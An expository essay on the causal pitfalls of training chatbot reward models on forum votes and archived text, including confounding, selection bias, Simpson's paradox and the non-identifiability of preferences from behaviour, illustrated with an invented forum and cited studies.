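# Learning preferences from existing human-written text when the process that produced it is unknown

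## Why preferences in existing text are a causal question

Developers usually train chatbots in two stages. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and the developers then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. The second stage needs a measure of preference, commonly a reward model, which gives a text a score meant to reflect how much people prefer it. Developers commonly build reward models by paying annotators to compare answers in pairs.

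Forums, comment sections and archives are a cheaper source because they already hold vast amounts of human writing with votes, ratings or clicks attached. A developer can train a reward model on this material without collecting new judgments. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, counted thousands of datasets on the Hugging Face hub, a public repository, that attach a reader's response to a single text, but fewer than 50 that contain paired answers with a recorded choice. More recently, *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) studied preference learning on human-written answers from the question site Stack Exchange and from SHP, a collection of Reddit comments and their scores. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, proposed a way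 to train reward models on what users click, copy or skip.

Forum text is observational data. Authors chose what to write and where, readers chose what to open and whether to vote, moderators deleted some of it, and whoever collected the text kept only part of what remained. Someone who downloads an old forum dump may know very little about this generating process, but a reward model trained on the dump learns the effects of the process along with the readers' preferences. Separating the two is a causal problem of a kind that epidemiologists and economists have long faced with data they did not generate themselves.

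### From votes to a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual construction, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. Each text $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers text $i$ to text $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns the strength into a score $r_i$ that can take any value, and the probability becomes the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in scores:

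$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score difference of 0 gives each text an even chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

To fit the scores, developers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs one number for each text. They then minimise $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over the recorded comparisons, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen text and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen text scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The loss does not depend on why a text won, and over many comparisons it is lowest when the predicted win rates match those in the data.

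Votes on single texts can also be converted into Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose a share $q_A$ of the texts of kind A received an upvote, and a share $q_B$ of kind B. We pair A texts with B texts at random, keep the pairs in which exactly one text has an upvote, and count that text as the winner. The ratio of A's wins to B's is then $q_A(1-q_B)$ to $q_B(1-q_A)$. The difference in Bradley-Terry scores is the logarithm of this ratio, which equals the difference in log-odds, $\ln\frac{q_A}{1-q_A} - \ln\frac{q_B}{1-q_B}$.

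Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which the model's single score cannot represent. The causal problem is separate and arises even where the formula fits perfectly. It also matters more than errors of scale. Sun and Shen (2024) stress in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank texts correctly, so stretching or squeezing the true reward does no harm. But the causal problem can reverse the reward's sign, and a chatbot trained on a reversed reward would write more of what readers like less.

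Learning from a forum dump is offline learning, meaning that the dataset is fixed and the developer can't run new trials. With a live system, the developer could show a different answer to a similar reader and observe the result. Offline, the developer has only the combinations of reader and answer that occurred. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes how this shifts the bottleneck from exploration to coverage, which is how well the old data represent the choices the new system will make. Where coverage fails completely, no sample size guarantees an improvement without further assumptions.

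### Two readings of a high score

Potential outcomes, a notation from statistics, let us state exactly how "texts like this scored well" differs from "this text would score well with these readers." For each reader $i$ and each text $x$, let $Y_i(x)$ be the response that the reader would give to the text, whether or not they ever saw it. We observe at most a tiny fraction of these responses.

"Texts like this scored well" is a claim about $E[Y \mid X = x]$, the average response among the people who read $x$. "This text would score well with these readers" is a claim about $E[Y(x)]$, the average response if everyone in the population read $x$. Lin and colleagues give an example in which these averages differ. People who use hate speech are more likely to open hateful posts and to rate them highly. Hateful posts therefore get better ratings than they would from the whole population, and a language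 model trained on those ratings may fail to unlearn hate speech.

For some purposes the first quantity is enough. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* that yellow fingertips can predict gum disease, because smokers tend to have both. A dentist can use the fingertips to guess who is at risk, but cleaning them would not prevent the disease. Similarly, a forum can use past averages to guess which of today's posts will score highly. Training a chatbot is more like cleaning the fingertips, because it changes what gets written without changing the readers, so the developer needs $E[Y(x)]$.

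The mistake is easy to make with machine-generated logs too. Frauen and colleagues describe a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several language models. If it sends the hard queries to the larger model, that model's average rating can fall below the smaller one's even though it would do better on any given query. For preference data, they similarly propose treating the prompt as the context, the pair of answers shown as the treatment, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. The potential outcome $Y(a_1, a_2)$ is then the choice the annotator would make if shown answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ side by side.

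### An invented forum

A small invented example, where the correct result is known, shows the size of the problem. A forum has 1,000 answers, half in expert threads and half in casual ones. Each answer is either technical (full of jargon and formulas) or plain. Each answer has one reader, who comes from the same thread and either upvotes it or does not.

| Thread type | Technical answers | Upvoted | Plain answers | Upvoted |
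|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Casual | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 310 (62%) | 500 | 240 (48%) |

Overall, technical answers win by 62% to 48%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs would score them 0.57 higher, which corresponds to winning 64% of the decided comparisons. Yet technical answers lose by 10 percentage points in both expert and casual threads, with score differences of −0.54 and −0.44 respectively. By construction, thread type is the only thing in this forum that influences both an answer's style and its reception, so the true effect of technical style is −10 percentage points for both audiences, and the naive reward has the wrong sign.

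The gap between +14 and −10 comes from where the answers appear. Expert threads contain 80% of the technical answers but only 20% of the plain ones, and expert readers upvote 40 points more often than casual readers, whatever the style. Technical answers therefore gain (0.80 − 0.20) × 40 = 24 points from thread type rather than style, which turns −10 into +14. Thread type is a confounder, meaning that it influences both which text appears and how readers receive it.

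Methods that guard against errors from small samples do not help here. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a learner that must choose among several options using old data and may pick one that looks good only because a handful of trials went well. The remedy is pessimism, which means comparing the options by the lower ends of their confidence intervals. In the forum, those lower ends are about 58% for technical answers and 44% for plain ones, so a pessimistic learner also picks technical answers.

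Reversals like this one are called Simpson's paradox, and they occur in real forums. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, looked for them in Stack Exchange data from 2008 to 2014. For each of the 110 ordered pairs of eleven features describing answers and their writers, they checked whether the trend in acceptance (the asker's choice of a best answer) with one feature vanished or reversed when they split the data by the other. It did for seven pairs. In one of them, answers written later in a sitting were more likely to be accepted across the whole site, but less likely when compared among sittings of equal length. The site-wide trend arises because only long sittings contain a fifth answer, and long sittings come from users whose answers do well anyway. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) reports another case from Reddit, where the average comment grew shorter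 over the years even though every yearly cohort of users, after an initial drop, wrote longer ones, because later cohorts started with shorter comments.

The count of seven pairs in 110 may understate confounding, because the search counted only trends that vanished or reversed, and a confounder can halve or double an effect without doing either. Alipourfard and colleagues also show that a reversal requires the grouping variable to be associated with the feature under study and the outcome to differ between groups. These two conditions correspond to the two factors in the forum's bonus, 0.60 and 40 points, and the bonus disappears if either factor is zero.

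Splitting the data does not always give the right figures. In another of the seven reversals, users who have written more answers do better overall, but they do worse when compared with users of equal reputation. Reputation on Stack Exchange comes largely from votes and acceptances, so if two users have the same reputation but one has written many more answers, that user's answers were weaker on average. The split therefore compares weaker writers with stronger ones, and it gives no reason to think that writing more makes anyone worse. Splitting by thread type is right in the invented forum because the thread type exists before anyone writes an answer.

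### Three conditions

Let $C$ be the recorded facts about the situation, here the thread type. If three conditions hold, we can use past averages within each group to estimate how its readers would respond to a text. Epidemiologists developed these conditions for treatments and diseases, and they also apply to texts and votes, though less neatly.

Consistency requires that if reader $i$ saw text $x$, the recorded response is the one that reader would give to $x$, so $Y_i = Y_i(x)$. This condition is ambiguous when $x$ is a category such as "technical answer", which covers both a clear derivation and a string of acronyms. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, discuss the same difficulty with breastfeeding, which varies in duration and mode. They explain that an overall effect can still be recovered,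 but it is specific to the mix of versions in the population, and the analyst must also account for whatever influences both the treatment and its version. In the forum example, the effect of −10 points applies to the mix of technical answers that members happened to write, and a chatbot's technical answers could be a different mix. Consistency can also fail when readers affect each other, as when a voter sees that an answer already has forty upvotes. Lin and colleagues assume there is no such influence, which is the usual assumption in the literature.

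The absence of unmeasured confounding, which epidemiologists also call exchangeability, requires that within each group the choice of text is unrelated to how its readers would respond, so that $Y(x)$ is independent of $X$ given $C$. Random assignment ensures this. Lin and colleagues treat datasets from crowdsourcing platforms as randomised experiments because the platforms assign texts to annotators at random. On a forum, where nobody assigns texts, the condition holds only if $C$ contains every common cause of text and response, or enough of them to block their influence.

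Positivity requires that every kind of text have some chance of appearing in every relevant group, so that $P(X = x \mid C = c) > 0$. The invented forum meets this condition because a fifth of the answers in casual threads are technical. If none were, we could not learn from the data how casual readers respond to jargon. Applied to individual texts, the condition fails for any real corpus, because each answer appears in only one thread. Analysts therefore group texts into kinds. Broader kinds make positivity easier to satisfy, but they contain more varied texts, which weakens consistency. Lin and colleagues need a related condition, that the model generate only texts that could have appeared in the experiment. They expect this to cause little trouble in practice because developers often tune the model to that type of text beforehand. Their condition can hold even if some audiences never saw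 some kinds of text.

With all three in place, the would-be average follows from the record:

$$E[Y(x)] = \sum_c E[Y(x)\mid C=c]\,P(C=c)$$
$$= \sum_c E[Y(x)\mid X=x, C=c]\,P(C=c)$$
$$= \sum_c E[Y\mid X=x, C=c]\,P(C=c).$$

The top line merely averages over groups. To reach the middle line one replaces all the readers in a group by those who actually got $x$; exchangeability permits the swap, and positivity guarantees that such readers exist. Consistency then turns the would-be response into the recorded one. For the forum the result is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50% for technical answers and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60% for plain ones. The naive average uses the same four percentages with different weights, $P(C=c \mid X=x)$ in place of $P(C=c)$, and this is where the extra 24 points enter. (Reweighting the individual answers leads to the same correction.)

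An unknown generating process undermines exchangeability most. The votes alone cannot show that the data include every common cause, so the case for exchangeability has to rest on knowledge of how people found threads and why authors wrote as they did, and that knowledge is missing. If a scrape keeps the text and the score but drops the thread, analysts can no longer adjust for the thread, which is a confounder. Positivity is easier to check, because an analyst can count the answers in each cell, but only if the data record which thread each answer came from. Violations of consistency are harder to notice. The archive may hold an edited text that differs from the one voters read, or may not record that an answer appeared at the top of the page.

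### Confounding and selection bias as diagrams

Votes can also mislead in a second way, which people often confuse with the first. A causal diagram shows the difference. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes such a diagram as a picture of the data-generating process, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from cause to effect.

The diagram for confounding has three variables: thread type, style and upvote. The arrow from style to upvote represents the effect of interest. Thread type has arrows to both style and upvote, which creates an association between them that doesn't come from how readers react to style. Comparing answers within one type of thread removes this association.

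In selection bias, the arrows are reversed, so style and upvotes both point to a third variable, whether the answer is still in the archive. The bias appears only when the analyst looks at just the surviving answers. Suppose readers do not care about style, and half of 100 technical answers and half of 100 plain ones receive an upvote. Moderators then delete half of the plain answers that got no upvote, and nothing else. The archive now holds 100 technical answers with 50 upvotes and 75 plain ones with 50 upvotes, so readers appear to prefer plain style by 67% to 50%.

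*COSMOS-E*, guidance for reviewers of observational studies, warns that authors often write "selection bias" when they mean confounding, where the groups being compared differed from the start. The distinction matters because a common cause must be held fixed to remove confounding, but holding a common effect fixed creates selection bias. For example, if style and votes both help an answer reach the front page, adjusting for whether it got there can introduce bias.

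Selection can also affect which responses are recorded, even when no texts are missing. Wang and colleagues write the record of a copied answer as $Y = Y^{*} \cdot T$, where $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user liked the answer and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. Users copy good factual answers into their documents but rarely copy conversational replies, even ones they enjoyed. A reward model that counts every uncopied answer as a dislike would therefore penalize replies for being conversational. Wijesuriya and colleagues distinguish another form of selection, in which the causal diagram contains no false path but the sample over-represents people for whom the effect is unusually large or small. For example, if the members who vote are those with the strongest feelings about jargon, the votes can accurately reflect the voters' preferences but be a poor measure of the whole readership's.

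We can't tell from counts alone which diagram produced them. Without its thread labels, the invented forum's data show 310 upvotes on 500 technical answers and 240 on 500 plain ones. These totals could come from a forum with a single audience that likes technical answers 14 points better, or from the forum in the table, whose readers like them 10 points less. They could also come from a forum whose readers are indifferent and upvote 48% of everything, if its members wrote 646 technical answers and its moderators removed 146 of the 336 that got no upvote. Frauen and colleagues call an effect identifiable when the data and explicit assumptions together determine it uniquely, but these totals fit effects of +14, −10 and 0. A corpus a hundred times as large from the same forum would narrow the margin of error around the 14 points from about 6 points to 0.6, but all three explanations would still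 fit.

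## What a reward learned from a corpus measures

Upvotes are only one kind of judgment people leave on texts. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts without asking anyone for comparisons, and sorted them by who made them. Gatekeepers, such as conference reviewers and Reddit moderators, accept or reject every submission. Curators, such as prize juries, pick a few winners from a large pool. Communities vote, cite or follow. A single conference paper can carry labels of all three kinds, but acceptance reflects the opinion of a few reviewers who had to read it, while citations depend on later authors' habits and on whether those authors have heard of the paper.

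Spangher and colleagues also compared how accurately written criteria and a model trained directly on the texts could predict each signal. The criteria came closest to the trained model on curated choices and fell furthest short on community votes. A reward model trained on votes therefore picks up regularities that nobody has managed to put into words, which makes it hard to tell by inspection whether they are matters of taste. The team screened out features that carry information from outside the text, such as the time of posting, but such screening works best when one knows what to look for.

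Clicks and copies record what readers did, not what they thought. A reader clicks on a headline before seeing the article, so the click shows curiosity rather than satisfaction. Copying comes after reading and shows that the text was useful, though Wang and colleagues warn that a missing copy does not mean dislike. Edits provide two versions of a text on the same topic. When a Wikipedia editor reverts a change as suspected vandalism, we can infer that the editor preferred the restored version. But such pairs mostly teach a model to recognise vandalism, and avoiding vandalism is a small part of what people want from a text. The weakest signal is that somebody wrote a text and nobody removed it, but it is the only signal available for every text in an archive.

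### Forum scores as training data

Large-scale use of these signals for chatbots goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language-model training and training on paid comparisons. They scored each answer to a Stack Exchange question as $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with negative votes got −1. They then sampled two answers with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. On this scale, 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3, and acceptance adds about as much as doubling the votes.

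The dataset contained 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit comments and 1.4 million from Wikipedia reverts. For Reddit, the team removed deleted comments and kept only the forums they believed had the best data, so their choices became part of the process that generated the data. Large models that had gone through the extra training stage needed fewer paid comparisons to reach a given accuracy on later tasks.

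Askell and colleagues found that pretraining worked better when the model learned only to label answers as good or bad than when it learned to rank them. The difference was about 5 percentage points of accuracy after further training on 500 comparisons. They suspected that the ranking model had to unlearn the forum's ranking when the later task ranked texts differently. They tested this with 676 invented symbols in an arbitrary order, and found that pretraining on a sufficiently scrambled order was worse than no pretraining. They also found that training on the forum comparisons alone transferred poorly, and suspected that the model was learning trivial features such as length. Adding an ordinary language-modelling objective on the better text fixed this.

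The forum scores were a starting point, which paid comparisons later corrected. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) rebuilt a similar setup without the correction and found that the model picked up even a greeting that showed only the weekday of posting.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They first trained a separate model for each of three sites, on 800,000 pairs each, and tested how often it agreed with people choosing between chatbot answers. The Stack Exchange model agreed 62.8% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Votes from different sites are evidently not interchangeable as training data. More training then made the models steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and the largest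 model also got better at recognising correct ones. But more data did not help on tests of subjective preference.

Part of the reason is style. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when the winning answer was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. It relied on length more than the voters did. This dependence faded with training, while many of the judges behind the subjective tests still favoured long answers. Yet even after the team controlled for length and formatting, more data brought no improvement, and Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the forum's preferences still conflict with the judges'. I would expect such a conflict if votes measure the tastes of Stack Exchange readers under Stack Exchange conditions. But noisy tests could also explain the lack of improvement, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

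Projects in 2026 are often narrower. *LLUMI* (2026) used Reddit votes to train a model that drafts replies to people seeking mental-health support. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) treated citations as the preferences of a research community. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback in ordinary user interactions, and these models matched or beat conventional ones, some much larger, on several standard tests.

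Most of this work compares texts that faced a similar audience. The texts in each of Askell's and *WorldPM*'s pairs answer the same question, *LLUMI*'s come from the same thread, and the citation pairs share a field and a year. In the invented forum, pairing answers within a thread type would restore the right sign. Matching controls for whatever the two texts share, but not for differences in timing, authorship and visibility within the pair.

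### Text without votes

Many archives have no votes. A developer can still treat common kinds of text as preferred, assuming that people write what they favour and communities remove what they dislike. The resulting bias has an exact formula under a simple model.

Suppose that writers facing prompt $x$ produce text $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is their reward, and that the text then survives into the archive with probability $s(x,y)$. The share of $y$ among the surviving texts for that prompt is

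$$P(y\mid x,\text{kept}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}\,s(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}\,s(x,y')}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P(y\mid x,\text{kept}) = r(x,y) + \log s(x,y) - \log K(x),$$

where $K(x)$ is the denominator. It is the same for every text that answers $x$, so it drops out when we compare two of them. The survival term stays. If moderators and archivists keep every plain answer but only one technical answer in five, technical answers lose $\ln 5 = 1.61$ points of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a technical answer that writers favour just as much as a plain one would then win only one comparison in six.

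Deleting texts at a constant rate does not affect the learned reward, because the survival rate is absorbed into $K(x)$. If deletion strictly follows preference, so that the survival rate $s$ is proportional to $e^{\gamma r}$ with $\gamma > 0$, the model learns $(1+\gamma)r$, which stretches the reward but keeps the ranking. Deletion can distort the ranking when the survival rates set by moderation and collection depend on something other than preference.

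The surviving text in the invented forum isn't enough to determine which style its writers preferred. The expert threads hold 400 technical answers and 100 plain ones, so a model fitted to the text alone would score technical style $\ln 4 = 1.39$ higher there. Suppose members had written 400 technical answers and 500 plain ones, and moderators had kept all the technical answers but only one in five of the plain ones. The archive would be the same, but the writers' own preference would be $\ln(400/500) = -0.22$, slightly towards plain style.

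The formula also assumes that $r$ is the writers' reward, which can differ from the readers'. Even though nobody deletes anything in the invented forum, expert threads contain four technical answers for every plain one, while the people reading those threads upvote plain answers more often. People write what comes easily to them as well as what they admire. If writing a text takes effort $c(x,y)$, measured on the same scale as $r$, the reward learned from the archive is $r - c + \log s$, so low-effort texts such as one-line replies look better than they are. Votes can lead writers to produce more of what readers like. *The Language of Approval* (2025) reports earlier research in which Reddit users whose posts did well went on to write posts that did better still. This makes the writers' reward a better guide to the voters' tastes, but anything that distorts the votes also affects what people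 write.

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, come close to using this formula in practice. Their method represents texts as points, with similar texts close together. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar past contexts, takes the replies that the community accepted there, and prefers candidate replies that lie where those accepted replies are dense. On Reddit data with votes, voters tended to prefer replies in denser regions. Gerard and Volkova then used the method to train models for communities without labelled preferences, including eating-disorder support groups.

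The check against votes is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about $\log s$. A comment that moderators removed before anyone voted on it has no score, so we can't tell how readers would have received it. Gerard and Volkova warn against reading acceptance as endorsement, since acceptance reflects the people most able or willing to take part.

Some methods avoid estimating density and train on pairs, with a real text as the chosen one and some other text as the rejected one. What they learn depends on where the rejected texts come from. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of chosen texts and $q(y\mid x)$ that of rejected ones. Given two texts $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ was the chosen one are $p(a)q(b)$ to $p(b)q(a)$. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such pairs therefore learns

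$$\log p(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x) + \text{a term depending only on } x.$$

Fan and colleagues trained a text reward model this way without labels in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026). The chosen text is the true continuation of a web page, and the rejected texts are continuations of other pages in the same training batch. Here $q$ is roughly how common a text is across all prompts. If a kind of text survives one time in five whatever the prompt, that factor appears in both $p$ and $q$ and cancels. Any preference that holds across all prompts also cancels, so clear writing gets no reward if readers value it under every prompt. The model mainly learns which continuation belongs to which page.

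When pairs set human text against machine text, the reward measures how those two sources differ. Askell and colleagues tried rejected samples from a language model trained to imitate the preferred texts. Wherever the model imitated them perfectly, $p$ equals $q$ and the reward is flat, so the comparison teaches only what the model got wrong. *LLUMI* added pairs in which the chosen text was one of the top two human comments and the rejected text was its own model's reply. These pairs can teach a model both what supportive people write and what marks a text as human.

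### Several kinds of author

So far one reward has described all the writers. Real forums have several kinds of author, and if kind $k$ writes a share $\pi_k(x)$ of the texts for prompt $x$, with its own reward $r_k$, the learned reward becomes

$$\log \sum_k \pi_k(x)\,\frac{e^{r_k(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)} + \log s(x,y) + \text{a term depending only on } x,$$

where $Z_k(x)$ makes each kind's probabilities add up to one. The shares count texts, not people. If a tenth of the members write 60% of the answers, they get 60% of the weight, and members who only read get none.

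The sum is inside the logarithm, so the result is not an average of the groups' rewards. Suppose half the answers in a thread come from members who joke half the time, and half from members who joke once in a hundred answers. Jokes make up 25.5% of the thread, which is a log-odds of −1.07. Averaging the two groups' log-odds would give −2.30. If the second group detested jokes and joked only once in ten thousand answers, the thread's log-odds would fall only to −1.10. People express dislike of something mostly by not writing it, and once they write it rarely, stronger dislike barely changes the corpus.

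When we alter a text slightly, the learned reward (leaving survival aside) changes by a weighted average of the changes in each group's log-probability. Each group's weight is its share of the people who write that kind of text. If experts write 80% of the technical answers, they get 80% of the weight in how the reward compares similar technical answers. Casual members get most of the weight for plain answers because they write most of them. A reward learned from a mixed forum can therefore follow different people's standards in different regions of the text, and we can't tell from the score where one region ends.

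### Why log-odds rewards do not average

Differences among readers create a second complication, which can be mistaken for confounding. Suppose every reader of the invented forum sees both styles, so that thread type no longer influences who reads what. Technical style still lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.54 among experts and by 0.44 among casual readers. In the whole population, half expert and half casual, approval falls from 60% to 50%, a drop of 0.41 in log-odds. This pooled drop is smaller than the drop in either group.

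The log-odds difference is smaller in the pooled data than in either audience because a one-point change in approval shifts the log-odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Approval falls by 10 points in each audience, from 80% to 70% among experts and from 40% to 30% among casual readers. In the pooled data it falls from 60% to 50%, where each point shifts the log-odds less. Statisticians call log-odds non-collapsible for this reason, while differences in percentage points are collapsible because the pooled difference is always an average of the group differences.

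When an audience is polarised, pooling its groups greatly understates the effect of a change of style. Suppose the change lowers the log-odds of approval by 2 in each of two equal groups, taking one from 98% approval to 88% and the other from 12% to 2%. Overall approval falls from 55% to 45%, a drop of only about 0.41 in log-odds. A reward model that cannot tell the groups apart would learn an effect only a fifth as large as the one on each reader.

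If adding thread type to a model changes the coefficient on style, the change may reflect confounding, non-collapsibility or both, so its size is a poor measure of the bias. The result also depends on how pairs are formed. If we draw equal numbers of pairs within expert threads and within casual threads, and fit one Bradley-Terry score to all of them, technical answers lose by 0.49 instead of 0.41, although neither figure contains any confounding.

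Non-collapsibility can't reverse a ranking on which all groups agree, but when they disagree, the overall ranking can depend on the scale used for averaging. Suppose one group approves of text A 99% of the time and text B 90%, and an equally large group approves of A 50% of the time and B 62%. B has the higher overall approval, by 76% to 74.5%, but A has the higher average log-odds, by 2.30 to 1.34, because the step from 90% to 99% is so large on that scale. Choosing between these averages means deciding how to weigh one group's near-unanimity against the other's mild preference, which causal correction can't settle.

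### From behaviour to preference

Even if we could infer from recorded behaviour how people would behave under other conditions, we would still have to infer what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. We observe only the combined result, which they call the policy.

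Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy. The proof pairs an arbitrary reward with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the observed policy. More observation does not help, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the policy.

The expert readers in the invented forum upvote plain answers more often than technical ones. They may prefer plain style, they may upvote whatever they manage to finish regardless of style, or they may prefer technical answers for themselves but vote to encourage people who write for beginners. All three explanations imply the same potential outcomes $Y_i(x)$ for every reader and text, so even a perfect experiment on votes could not distinguish them. Bradley-Terry training resolves this ambiguity by assuming that the probability of choosing a text rises with its reward. The earlier assumption that people write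 texts with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ resolves the same ambiguity for authors.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do, does not resolve this freedom. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and a few extra instructions turn a description of the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that follows the policy with no reward, or one that greedily maximises a reward for doing exactly what the person does. These degenerate pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible. A sensible pair, they argue, is longer because it must also specify which behaviours are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They note that people from different cultures, and even the same person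 on different occasions, judge mistakes differently.

The last step is the weak one, and they offer it as a conjecture. A sensible pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate what a person does, since the behaviour is complicated too. The sensible pair does contain more information than the policy, but so does every particular way of generating the policy, so this doesn't support the conjecture. The argument also seems to prove too much. One could split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in the same way, note that a "law" that merely lists every event is nearly as short as any other, and conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics.

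I think this objection succeeds against the conjecture but does not refute the more worrying result. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the sensible pair and have the planner minimise instead of maximise, the behaviour is identical and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore favours the right sign by a few symbols at most, and the number depends on the programming language. In physics, a doubly negated theory makes the same predictions, so the extra negations don't matter. But someone training a chatbot takes the reward out of the pair and maximises it with a different planner, and then the sign matters more than anything else. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the related point that we ascribe preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not to predict them better.

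According to Armstrong and Mindermann, normative assumptions fill the gap. These are beliefs about what people plausibly want or how rational they are, which observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests. For a forum, the assumption that readers mostly upvote what they want to see more of is enough to determine the sign of the reward, and it seems reasonable to me. A similar assumption about clicks is less safe, because people open headlines that they later wish they had skipped.

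Suppose the generating process were completely known, with a log of every draft, view and deletion, and that readers had seen answers at random. The developer could then establish from the log that technical style lowers the upvote rate by 10 percentage points in both audiences. The developer would still have to decide what an upvote expresses, which readers count and by how much, and what scale to use when combining the preferences of readers who disagree.

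## Who wrote, who read and when: confounding in votes

No public archive comes with such a log. It usually holds a text and a vote total, and the total depends on much besides the text. Let $S(x)$ be the set of readers who saw text $x$. Reader $i$ saw it beside the author's name $a$ and a running vote count $v_i$, which changed as votes came in. The number of upvotes is then

$$U(x) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} Y_i(x, a, v_i).$$

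The community, the time of posting and the rank on the page help determine which readers are in $S(x)$. The author's name and the running vote count affect how those readers respond. A reward model trained only on texts and vote totals has none of this information, so if technical writers are better known, or post at busier hours, it attributes their extra votes to technical style.

### Authors and their names

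Researchers can isolate the effect of a commenter's name on votes by hiding it from some viewers. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) did this on a social news site, where users share links and comment on them. *New Working Paper* (Taylor, 2014) had earlier described the design, in which a random 5% of viewers could not see who wrote a given comment. The experiment ran for 89 weeks and covered nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people. Both groups read the same comments, so a systematic difference in their votes must come from the name.

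Votes on the site varied with how much commenters posted, their reputation and reciprocity between users. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024) report in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media, Taylor et al. (2023)* that names accounted for 28% to 61% of that variation. The remainder presumably reflects what the commenters wrote. A reward model that never receives the names can still learn to reward phrasing that well-known authors share because of their fame.

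The research team also simulated a site that uses votes on anonymised comments in its ranking, and MIT Sloan reports that this improved the quality of what users saw. Such votes would suit reward training too, but few archives have them. On a site that ranks by votes, the author's name would still have some influence, because earlier voters who knew it would have affected where the comment appeared to those who didn't.

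Displayed credentials can affect votes, as names can. *Trust me, I have a Ph.D* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit communities whose members could display an academic degree, using propensity scores to compare posts that were alike in topic and other recorded features. In a community devoted to peer-reviewed science, posts with a displayed degree drew more votes and longer discussions, but the effect depended on the community. Degrees were not randomly assigned, so the difference may arise because people with doctorates write better about science.

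When authors' names are visible, analysts usually adjust for the author's record. *The Language of Approval* compares Reddit posts from the same community whose authors had similar posting rates, removal rates, account ages and average scores. After it also adjusts for day and hour, posts from accounts less than 90 days old have about 6% lower odds of reaching the top quarter of scores, which would lower a 25% chance by about one percentage point. The gap is small partly because past scores already capture much of an author's standing. The analysis also excludes people making their first post, because it requires each author to have posted during an earlier two-week window.

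The same analysis found that a one-standard-deviation increase in readability raised the odds of a high score by 65% for newcomers and 40% for older accounts. A reward learned mostly from established authors would understate how much readability helps a newcomer. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot test whether an unrecorded factor influences both language and votes. Their estimates from the two halves of the study period agreed fairly well (correlation 0.76), but a confounder that lasted all summer would produce the same agreement.

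A scrape that records an author's reputation today includes the votes on the text under study, whereas a measure taken before the post appeared does not. In *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025) matched highly upvoted Reddit users with similar users who had not been highly upvoted, and the upvoted users' later posts scored 57% higher. Better writing or the author's greater prominence could explain the difference.

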